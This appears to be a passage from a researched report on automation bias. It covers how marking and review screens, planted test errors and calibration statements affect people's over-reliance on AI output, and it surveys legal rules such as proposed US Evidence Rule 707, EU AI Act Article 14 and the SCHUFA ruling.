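The farming cooperative's board could not tell from three signed reports that the same agent had shaped them all. Software can record the agent's influence by storing its recommendation separately from the person's choice. Other design choices may help a reviewer notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested some of these practices and only proposed others.

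| Practice | Error it mainly addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label beside each value | Misattribution | Tested, with little sign that it makes people check harder |
| Separate fields, with nothing pre-filled | Both | Tested in part |
| Scale and wording unlike the profession's | Misattribution | Proposed |
| Provenance record that survives copying and export | Misattribution | Proposed |
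| Independent rating before the machine's appears | Both | Tested, with mixed results |
| Calibration statement beside a confidence grade | Over-deference | One favorable trial of a related design |
| Best case for each option | Over-deference | Mostly proposed |
| Planted wrong ratings | Over-deference | Common in experiments, untested as a workplace routine |

### Keeping the source with the number

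Many screens carry one general notice, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists disclaimers and extra clicks among the ways to slow users down at critical points. But a notice at the foot of the page doesn't show which numbers came from AI, and it is lost when someone copies a score into a school report. A label beside the score, such as "5 (marking system)", shows its source and takes up little screen space. The label helps only with misattribution, because people who know that a rating came from a machine seldom check it more closely.

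The school can also give the machine's mark its own field and leave the teacher's field empty until she types in it. A 5 in her field then always means that a teacher entered it. If the software fills in her field in advance, she can produce the same record by doing nothing. Highlighting GPT-4's labels in advance made the annotators of the New York quotes agree most often.

Reviewers may keep pre-filled text even when they reject the judgment it supports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI "Companion" that drafted reports on security alerts for analysts protecting a university network. Analysts who deleted its recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% among those who kept the recommendation. The reuse may have been justified, since an analyst can accept a description of an alert and disagree about what to do next. But unless the software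 marks the reused sentences, a later reader will take them for the analyst's own. Starting from an empty page would prevent this but lose most of the time the draft saves, whereas entering a mark out of ten in an empty field takes only one keystroke.

Distinct wording would make a machine's rating harder to mistake for a teacher's. The marking system could show "Software estimate: 5" and leave out the marking scheme's description of a 5, which implies that somebody looked for analysis in the essay. It could also use a scale of 100, so that a 48 in a file could not be mistaken for a teacher's mark. The evidence for these changes is indirect. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied more on an AI that was presented as an expert or that expressed confidence. But calling software an "AI nurse" didn't measurably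 raise its credibility, so plainer words may not lower it much. Teachers would also have to convert the second scale to their own, and would then see the software's rating as an ordinary mark again.

These measures fail if a mark is exported or copied without its source. A provenance record stores who or what produced a value, when, with which software version, and who changed it. The record must stay with the value, so export files need a source column, and text copied from the screen should paste as "5 (software estimate, not reviewed)". With such a record, the school whose scanner dropped pages for a month could have found the affected marks in minutes.

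The record also has to include more than the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who oversee an AI agent by reviewing its overall performance need a record of its actions, not of its predictions. For the history essay, it would be useful to record that the system received one page. However, nothing can stop someone from retyping the number without its source, and a head teacher might be tempted to rank staff using a log of how often each teacher changes a mark.

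### When correcting the machine takes more work

People can miss many errors even when every value carries a source label. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people in the United States judged whether greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports were correct. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, for example from business travel.) The researchers had chosen the values by hand to control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

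Everyone checked ten tables. At random, the researchers varied three features of the task:

- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- People who flagged an error either did or did not have to type the correct value.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Beck and colleagues measured undercorrection, the share of wrong values that a person accepted, and overcorrection, the share of right values that a person rejected.

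When people had to type the correct value, they accepted more wrong values. The researchers stress this drawback in the study's abstract, but the same people also rejected fewer right values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra step therefore seems to have made people less willing to object but no less accurate overall. How much that matters depends on which mistake is worse. A pupil whose essay lost a page is harmed when someone accepts a wrong value, which is the mistake that became more common.

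Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and a second group correct the ones the first group flags. A school could more easily ask the teacher to type a final mark whether or not she agrees with the machine's mark, so that accepting it takes as much work as changing it. The experiment did not test this approach.

Neither the first three values nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. People who missed the early errors may have had nothing to react to. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, by contrast, people overrode the AI more often when each answer could win or lose them money. A prize for the top tenth is a weaker incentive for people who doubt they can win it, and many of Beck's participants may already have been doing their best.

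Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey on AI and automation. The more skeptical respondents accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct ones. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts.

Suspicion helped in this analysis because more than half of the values were wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion will mostly produce false alarms, so the result doesn't justify a school recruiting skeptics. The study also measured attitudes without changing them, so it can't show that making people more skeptical would make them more accurate.

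The kind of error affected detection much more than the design of the task did. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Most errors in essay marking probably resemble the last kind. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so the time spent did not indicate who had misjudged it.

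Every participant saw a suggestion labeled as AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the label. The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of emissions, and ten tables may be too few to show the effects of fatigue.

### Judging before the machine's answer appears

If a teacher records her own mark before she sees the AI's, the school has evidence of her independent judgment, and she has a mark of her own to defend if the two differ. This practice addresses both misattribution and over-deference, but she has to read the whole essay first, which may use up the time the system was supposed to save.

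A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with a simulated AI. One asked people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it.

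The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. The AI misidentified the ingredient on a quarter of the questions. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
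| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-deference, although people with AI still did far worse on those questions than people without it. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing designs lost something when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives the accuracy on those questions, first with the suggestion shown at once and then with forcing:

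$$\frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} \approx 0.72 \qquad \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} \approx 0.67$$

If that loss is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time. It would still make sense where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. For the full decision, including the substitute, the benefit was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised their share of correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

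### Newer trials of timing

In a trial with doctors, answering before seeing the AI's opinion had no overall advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, which was not significantly different from 85%. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. Answering first also took about a minute and a half longer per case among clinicians who followed the instructions.

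However, the AI alone scored about 90%, so deferring to it was usually a good policy, and nobody planted errors in its answers. The trial therefore can't show which of the two ways of using the AI's advice better protects a doctor when that advice is bad.

The study did find a problem with asking the human first. Clinicians pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, only 3% of its lists contained all three diagnoses from a clinician who had worked alone on the same case. The AI's second opinion therefore partly repeated the clinician's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also found that a clinician's stated view can move a model toward a wrong answer.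 This is easy to fix, since the software can produce the AI's rating before it receives the human's.

Everett's system also combined the two opinions in a table that attributed each diagnosis to the clinician, the AI or both. A similar table would be useful on a marking screen, but the software has to display it reliably. Everett and colleagues report that the AI omitted the table in 10% of the cases in which the clinician had answered first.

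Committing to an answer before seeing an AI recommendation can preserve both right and wrong judgments. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff decided in simulated emergencies whether a patient needed treatments such as a blood transfusion, and an AI recommendation appeared partway through. Each participant made several decisions, which the researchers counted individually. When the recommendation was wrong, participants kept an earlier correct answer in 29 decisions and switched to a wrong one in two. When it was right, they corrected an earlier wrong answer in 15 decisions and kept a wrong one in 51. Participants chose when to answer, so those who answered early may have been more confident. By contrast, Anthropic's 50 analysts more often than not gave up a position that the agent opposed.

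*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on a system that withholds advice on two of eight tasks. Withholding advice could keep people in the habit of judging alone. But the AI's advice is always correct, so the experiment can't test whether the habit helps them catch errors.

Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial with real patients in which some doctors had a chatbot's report for the consultation. A classifier could not reliably distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without a report, which suggests that they weren't copying the report wholesale. Like the child-welfare workers who took calls, these doctors had evidence of their own. The comparison doesn't show what they did when a report was wrong, and the trial didn't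 test showing them the report at different times.

### Questions that interrupt approval

Some newer forcing designs show the machine's work immediately and then have the reviewer answer questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered "what if" a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth answered no such questions.

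People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions. The paper concludes that the assumption questions reduced overreliance, but its results are better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of question than of a benefit from adding either. Combining the two didn't help further. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a school that asked its teachers which kind to use could pick the worse one.

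For the history essay, a good question about assumptions might be "Did the system receive every page?" It gives the teacher something she can check, unlike "Are you sure?"

### Stating how often the system is right

A calibration statement replaces "90% confident" with the system's record, such as "Of 200 estimates with this grade, 148 were within a point of teachers' independent marks". This gives teachers a reason to check estimates they might otherwise defer to too readily. The school has to pay for the independent marks and collect new ones whenever the software or the kind of essay changes.

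There is less evidence that confidence figures alone help. One of Buçinca's comparison designs displayed "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" when the AI was unsure. People who used it did not perform significantly differently from people who saw only the suggestion and its explanation.

A June 2026 trial of more specific warnings had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

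The trial tested the general figure and the case-by-case warning together, so their effects can't be separated. The warning seems more likely to have produced the effect, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and can't identify the three bad ones. The case ratings were an average from three other language models, which makes them closer to a second machine opinion than to a calibration statement. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the interface would show a green light beside a wrong answer.

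### Asking for the best case for each option

The system could also give reasons for several marks instead of recommending one. It might justify an 8 because the account of events is accurate and detailed, and a 5 because the argument has no conclusion. A teacher with the second page in front of her would see at once that the reason for the 5 is mistaken.

Researchers call this approach evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions, then lists evidence for and against each plausible one, such as melanoma or basal cell carcinoma, without choosing between them. According to IT之家, Anthropic's researchers made a similar recommendation based on their 50 analysts, that agents present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's position first.

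This approach is still mainly a proposal, which Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) present as a long-term research agenda in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. Related experiments give some reason for caution. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a simpler design that showed people a model's two most likely answers. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but had no significant effect on questions the model had answered incorrectly. When the model was wrong, 61% of people adopted its suggestion. A design that had people answer parts of a question without seeing the model's answer didn't show the same pattern, though people did much worse with it when the model was right.

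Longer arguments may also persuade without informing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with lay people, found that adding written reasons to an AI's judgments made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. Those reasons supported only one answer, and arguments for competing answers might work differently. A planned successor to the Greek teachers' experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), could provide more evidence. The registered trial presents AI grades with and without a short rationale, and some of the grades are deliberately wrong, but the registry lists no results.

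Showing a case for a different rating adds reading time and can create false balance. If an essay clearly deserves an 8, a fluent case for a 5 makes an easy decision look difficult.

### Planting wrong ratings

A school can measure over-deference by showing teachers some machine marks it knows are wrong. Researchers routinely use this method. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, for instance, 44 physicians received either sound AI recommendations or a set that included deliberate errors. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

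Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted errors throughout a task and adapting the task to how people respond. A workplace could use the results to decide who needs more time or which errors need a better warning. Teachers who know that some marks are deliberately wrong may check more carefully, but planting wrong marks doesn't itself correct anything.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A school that planted only obvious slips would get a reassuring figure like Beck's 82%, when its teachers might be catching 31% of the errors that require judgment. Planting errors also takes teachers' time, could let a false mark reach a pupil, and can cause resentment among staff who feel that the school is trying to trick them. Using anonymous copies of last year's essays keeps false marks from reaching pupils, and announcing the practice in advance should reduce the resentment.

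### A redesigned marking screen

On the original screen, the teacher sees a scanned essay, a box headed "Teacher's mark" that already contains a 5, and an "Approve" button. A redesign that combines several of these practices might work as follows:

1. The screen shows the essay, the number of pages the system received and an empty box headed "Your mark". The system has already marked the essay, but its mark stays hidden.
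2. The teacher enters an 8. The software saves it with the time, and she can't change this entry later.
3. The machine's mark appears in a separate box as "Software estimate: 5, based on 1 page". Beneath it is the share of similar estimates that fell within a point of teachers' independent marks.
4. A third box, "Final mark", is empty. She types a number and selects or writes a reason, whether she agrees with the software or not.

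The fourth step makes approval take as much effort as correction. The reasons offered can follow those in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which trainee radiologists explained each change they made after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, which suggests they took a second look at the evidence. Others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment, which suggests deference. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

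No trial has tested this combination. Reading every essay unaided would also be slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows, and it recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. The school might use all four steps for essays near a pass mark and for a random tenth of the rest.

The invented log below covers eight essays, and the school deliberately gave five of them wrong machine marks. Two other teachers independently agreed on the reference mark for each essay, which stays hidden from the teacher.

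| Essay | First human mark | Machine mark | Final mark | Reason | Reference mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 8 | Second page missing | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | Agree | 6 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 | Trusted the software more | 7 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 7 | Software noted a point I missed | 7 |
| E | 4 | 7 | 4 | Answers a different question | 4 |
| F | 7 | 7 | 7 | Agree | 7 |
| G | 7 | 8 | 7 | Kept my mark | 5 |
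| H | 6 | 3 | 6 | Software misread handwriting | 6 |

Suppose a mark counts as wrong if it is more than one point from the reference. The machine was wrong on A, C, E, G and H. The teacher's final mark was right on A, E and H:

$$\text{share of wrong machine marks corrected} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

She changed the machine's mark on all five, so a school that counted every change as a correction would report 100%.

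The teacher's first marks show that her errors on C and G had different causes. Both final marks are one point from the machine's and two points from the reference, so the two cases would look alike in a log without first marks. She marked C correctly at first, then moved two thirds of the way toward the machine's mark. Her mark on G was wrong before she saw the machine's. A warning about the software might have helped with C, but G calls for a discussion of the marking scheme. The log also records a benefit on D, where the machine's mark led her to correct her own error.

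Five wrong marks are far too few to judge a teacher by. If a teacher corrects three of the five, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 60 corrected out of 100, the range would be about 50% to 70%, so the school would do better to combine several teachers' logs over a term than to judge one teacher on a single afternoon.

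## Legal rules for machine output that stands in for an expert

A school is free to ignore the marking screen described above, but some laws impose duties on people who present or rely on a machine's judgment. The most detailed public argument about what those duties should be concerns Rule 707, a proposed rule of evidence for US federal courts.

### The gap beside Rule 702

Ordinary witnesses in federal court mainly report what they saw or did. Rule 702 also lets a qualified expert give an opinion, such as whether a surgeon should have noticed a fracture. The side calling the expert must first show the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. The other side can then cross-examine the expert in front of the jury.

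A machine's opinion may reach the jury without the checks that apply to expert testimony. Suppose the pupil loses a scholarship over the history essay and the parents sue. The school's office manager testifies that she scanned the essay and the marking system gave it a 5. She offers no opinion about the essay, so Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to her, and cross-examining her would show only that she ran the system. According to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

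Other rules don't fill the gap. A party can use a written certificate to show that a printout came from the marking system, but the certificate isn't evidence that the essay deserves a 5. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone said outside court, so that the other side can question the speaker. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI, because nobody can cross-examine software.

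### What Rule 707 would require

The two-sentence version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. When the same content would count as expert testimony from a person, the judge could admit it only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments".

In the scholarship case, the school would have to show that the 5 rested on sufficient facts or data. It couldn't do so for a mark based on half an essay, even if the system had an excellent accuracy record on complete essays. A draft note to the rule lists other things for judges to consider, including whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether its records are enough to reproduce the output, and whether its tests resemble the case at hand.

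The note advises judges to exclude a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert could still overcome this objection by explaining how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

### What the jury would hear

Even reliable machine output would differ from an expert's opinion at trial. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) tentatively approved language on this difference at its November 2025 meeting. Lawyers can question a human expert, and jurors can judge the answers. Lawyers can challenge machine output with contrary data or an expert of their own, but they can't question the machine about what material it took into account.

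The draft note therefore encourages judges to consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong. In the November version, jurors would also be told not to assume the output is reliable "or unreliable" just because a machine produced it. The version in the Committee's May 2026 report leaves out "or unreliable", so it still warns against automation bias but no longer against algorithm aversion. The earlier wording seems better, because people make both errors and the judge has already found the output reliable enough to admit.

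Either warning may have little effect, since a similar one made little difference to Skitka's students, and jurors have only the evidence that the lawyers present. The May draft mentions a more useful approach, in which the opponent might show that the machine has given inconsistent results. If the marking system gave the same essay a 5 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, jurors would have a specific reason to doubt the 5.

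### Is the rule needed?

Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, told the Committee in May 2026 that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet arisen. She argued that judges could already require experts under their general power to manage testimony. Written testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), also called the situation "improbable" because offering such technical evidence without an expert would be risky for the party.

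Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that investigators use to extract data from phones. She said an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that changes if someone feeds the contents into an AI tool that infers who has a relationship with whom. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the Committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

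Both accounts come from people with a stake in the answer, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new requirements and defendants would often benefit. A survey of federal judges doesn't settle the matter either, because its questions were about deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that a party presents as real. The defenders have the better argument on the text of the rules, because a judge can already admit a machine's conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702, but it is much less clear how often that happens.

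The answer also depends on how many harmless tools the rule would cover. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that "machine" is so vague that the rule, taken literally, would cover any computer printout. The Committee has since replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", using a definition from a 2020 statute that covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Department of Justice remains dissatisfied, partly because many tools that courts use every day combine AI with other technology.

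### Would it invite evidence without experts?

Some opponents think the rule would make matters worse. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warns that it would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". The worry is that more lawyers will offer a machine's opinion without an expert once a rule describes how to get it admitted.

Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the draft, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that adding a requirement where none clearly exists makes admission harder. But her answer doesn't quite cover lawyers who now hire an expert out of caution and might stop if a rule set out how to do without one.

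The Committee considered three revised versions in response:

1. An expert must show the judge that the output is reliable.
2. An expert must ordinarily do so, but in exceptional circumstances other proof is enough, such as convincing validation tests.
3. An expert must also appear at trial, where the other side can cross-examine them.

Members preferred the second version. Roth pointed out that it refers to "providing" an expert, which she took to mean that an affidavit might be enough. The jury could then hear the machine's conclusion without seeing an expert. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The third version would solve that problem, but Rule 707 would then add almost nothing to Rule 702.

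### Is a machine's output testimony?

Under Rule 707, a judge evaluates machine output as if a witness had said it. The comparison is odd because software has no qualifications and takes no oath, and some commenters wanted separate standards for machines. The Committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, advised against this because Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI. With separate standards, the same output would be subject to a different test depending on whether an expert presented it.

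Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Witnesses generally couldn't repeat what ChatGPT "told" them, just as they can't repeat what a neighbor told them, and courts would use the existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. This would keep out the police officer's testimony without requiring the judge to investigate how ChatGPT works. The exceptions fit AI less naturally. One admits what people blurt out in shock, on the theory that they had no time to make anything up, and it's hard to see how that could apply to a chatbot. The exceptions for routine business records and for statements with other guarantees of trustworthiness look more promising.

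### How the proposal stalled

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

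On May 7, 2026, the Committee decided not to advance proposed Evidence Rule 707. Members agreed that the revised text would need a second round of public comment, but they first wanted AI specialists and practicing lawyers to discuss it at a mini-conference in the fall. They reported this to the committee above them for its June meeting. The judiciary's next set of proposals, published in August as U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), included changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707.

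Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the Committee's October 15, 2026 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are the subject of a separate draft rule. It is unclear whether Rule 707 will be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that the rule would not take effect for more than three years.

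### Rules about the person who relies on the score

Rule 707 concerns the quality of the output, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) concerns the people who oversee it. The supplier of a "high-risk" system must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls "automation bias", and disregard or reverse its output. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include evaluating what students have learned, so the marking system would probably qualify.

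Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The duty to let people override the output is more concrete, but a screen with an "Approve" button and an editable box might satisfy it even if no teacher ever edits the box. A supplier that tested whether teachers catch planted errors on its screen would have much better evidence of whether oversight works.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as education and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A school buying a marking system should check which date applies.

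Under British public law, an official given a power to decide by Parliament must actually exercise it. In the *Lavender* case of 1970, a minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court overturned the refusal because he had in effect let another minister decide. By the same reasoning, a council officer who adopts a risk score without considering the case has left the decision to the software. Zerilli and colleagues rely on this argument when they warn that uncritical reliance probably breaches an official's duty.

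The officer could answer that a good score deserves weight. In *British Oxygen*, also from 1970, the House of Lords accepted that officials may follow a general policy as long as they will listen to anyone with something new to say. An officer could presumably give a score considerable weight on the same condition. This condition roughly matches the earlier distinction between sensible deference and automation bias, because both depend on whether the officer would respond to evidence about the particular case. However, applying these precedents to software is an argument by analogy. They also bind mainly public bodies, and a council that loses may only have to decide again, perhaps with the same result.

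The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its *SCHUFA* ruling (case C-634/21, December 2023) by asking whether a credit score was itself the decision. A lender had refused a loan applicant after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing, but SCHUFA said that it only supplied a score and the lender decided.

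The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender could not explain the score. The German court that referred the case had said that the bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The score can therefore count as the decision even if a person signs the refusal.

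The ruling still binds courts throughout the EU, though the Commission's November 2025 package also proposed rewording the provision that the ruling interprets. The law allows some automated decisions, for example when the person explicitly consents, but generally requires safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene. That human could also defer to the score, so the safeguard depends on how well they review the decision.

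### Rules about what the reader is told

California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using words, letters or phrases in the product or its advertising that imply the AI holds a health-care license. They also may not imply that a licensed person is giving the advice when none is. The state boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

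An "AI nurse" like the one in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues would clearly have trouble complying with AB 489. The "AI" label makes it clear that no human is involved, but "nurse" may still suggest a nurse's qualification. The title made little difference to average credibility in that experiment, so the law may not change patients' opinions much, but it still prevents a false claim. Unlike the right of publicity in the Grammarly suit, AB 489 can apply even if the company used no real person's name.

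The law doesn't cover a real doctor who signs a machine's advice. Another California law, AB 3030, requires clinics to add a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, but it exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. This exemption is reasonable when the review is genuine, but a doctor who approves a message without properly reviewing it removes the one sign that a machine wrote it.

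Since January 1, 2025, the US health department's HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified health-record software to let users see up to 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These include the tool's purpose, uses the developer warns against, the data used to develop it, and how it performed in testing. A doctor who sees a high risk of sepsis could check whether the developer had tested the tool on patients like hers.

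Source attributes describe the tool in general, so a doctor can't tell from them that today's prediction used the wrong blood test. The rule also requires access to the information but doesn't require showing it beside the score, and a busy doctor may never open the page. The information is probably more useful to hospital staff choosing which tool to buy. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirements for AI as part of HTI-5, a wider cut in certification rules. Removing them would reduce developers' paperwork, but hospitals would have to negotiate for the same information.

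### What each rule could do about a wrong score

| Rule | Main target | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 707 | Reliability of the output | The party offering it in court | Draft, not in force |
| HTI-1 | Information about reliability | Health-software developers | Applied from January 2025; cut proposed that December |
| Article 14 | The reviewer's conduct | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Originally due August 2026; delay proposed |
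| British judicial review | The reviewer's conduct | Public officials | Established law, applied to AI by analogy |
| *SCHUFA* | How strongly a decision relies on the score | Companies that produce scores | Binding EU case law |
| AB 489 | The label | Developers and deployers of health AI | In force since January 2026 |

A rule that addresses one problem can leave others unsolved. An honestly labeled chatbot could comply with AB 489 and still give terrible advice. A reliable risk score could pass Rule 707, but an official who adopted it without thinking could still act unlawfully under British law. An official who considered every case carefully could still be misled by an untested score.

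Rule 707 also covers only output that a party presents as coming from AI. If one of Anthropic's 50 analysts testified about the farming cooperative, Rule 702 would apply, and the judge could examine the coding agent's part in the analysis if someone raised it. But few of those analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so a lawyer who didn't know to ask might cross-examine one of them without learning that the agent had suggested the method.

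Rules about conduct also depend on records. Showing that a lender draws strongly on a score requires knowing how often the lender departs from it. A claimant needs more than a signature to show that a council officer merely adopted a score. A log like the one for the redesigned marking screen could provide that evidence, and it would also protect an officer who considered the case properly and agreed with the machine.
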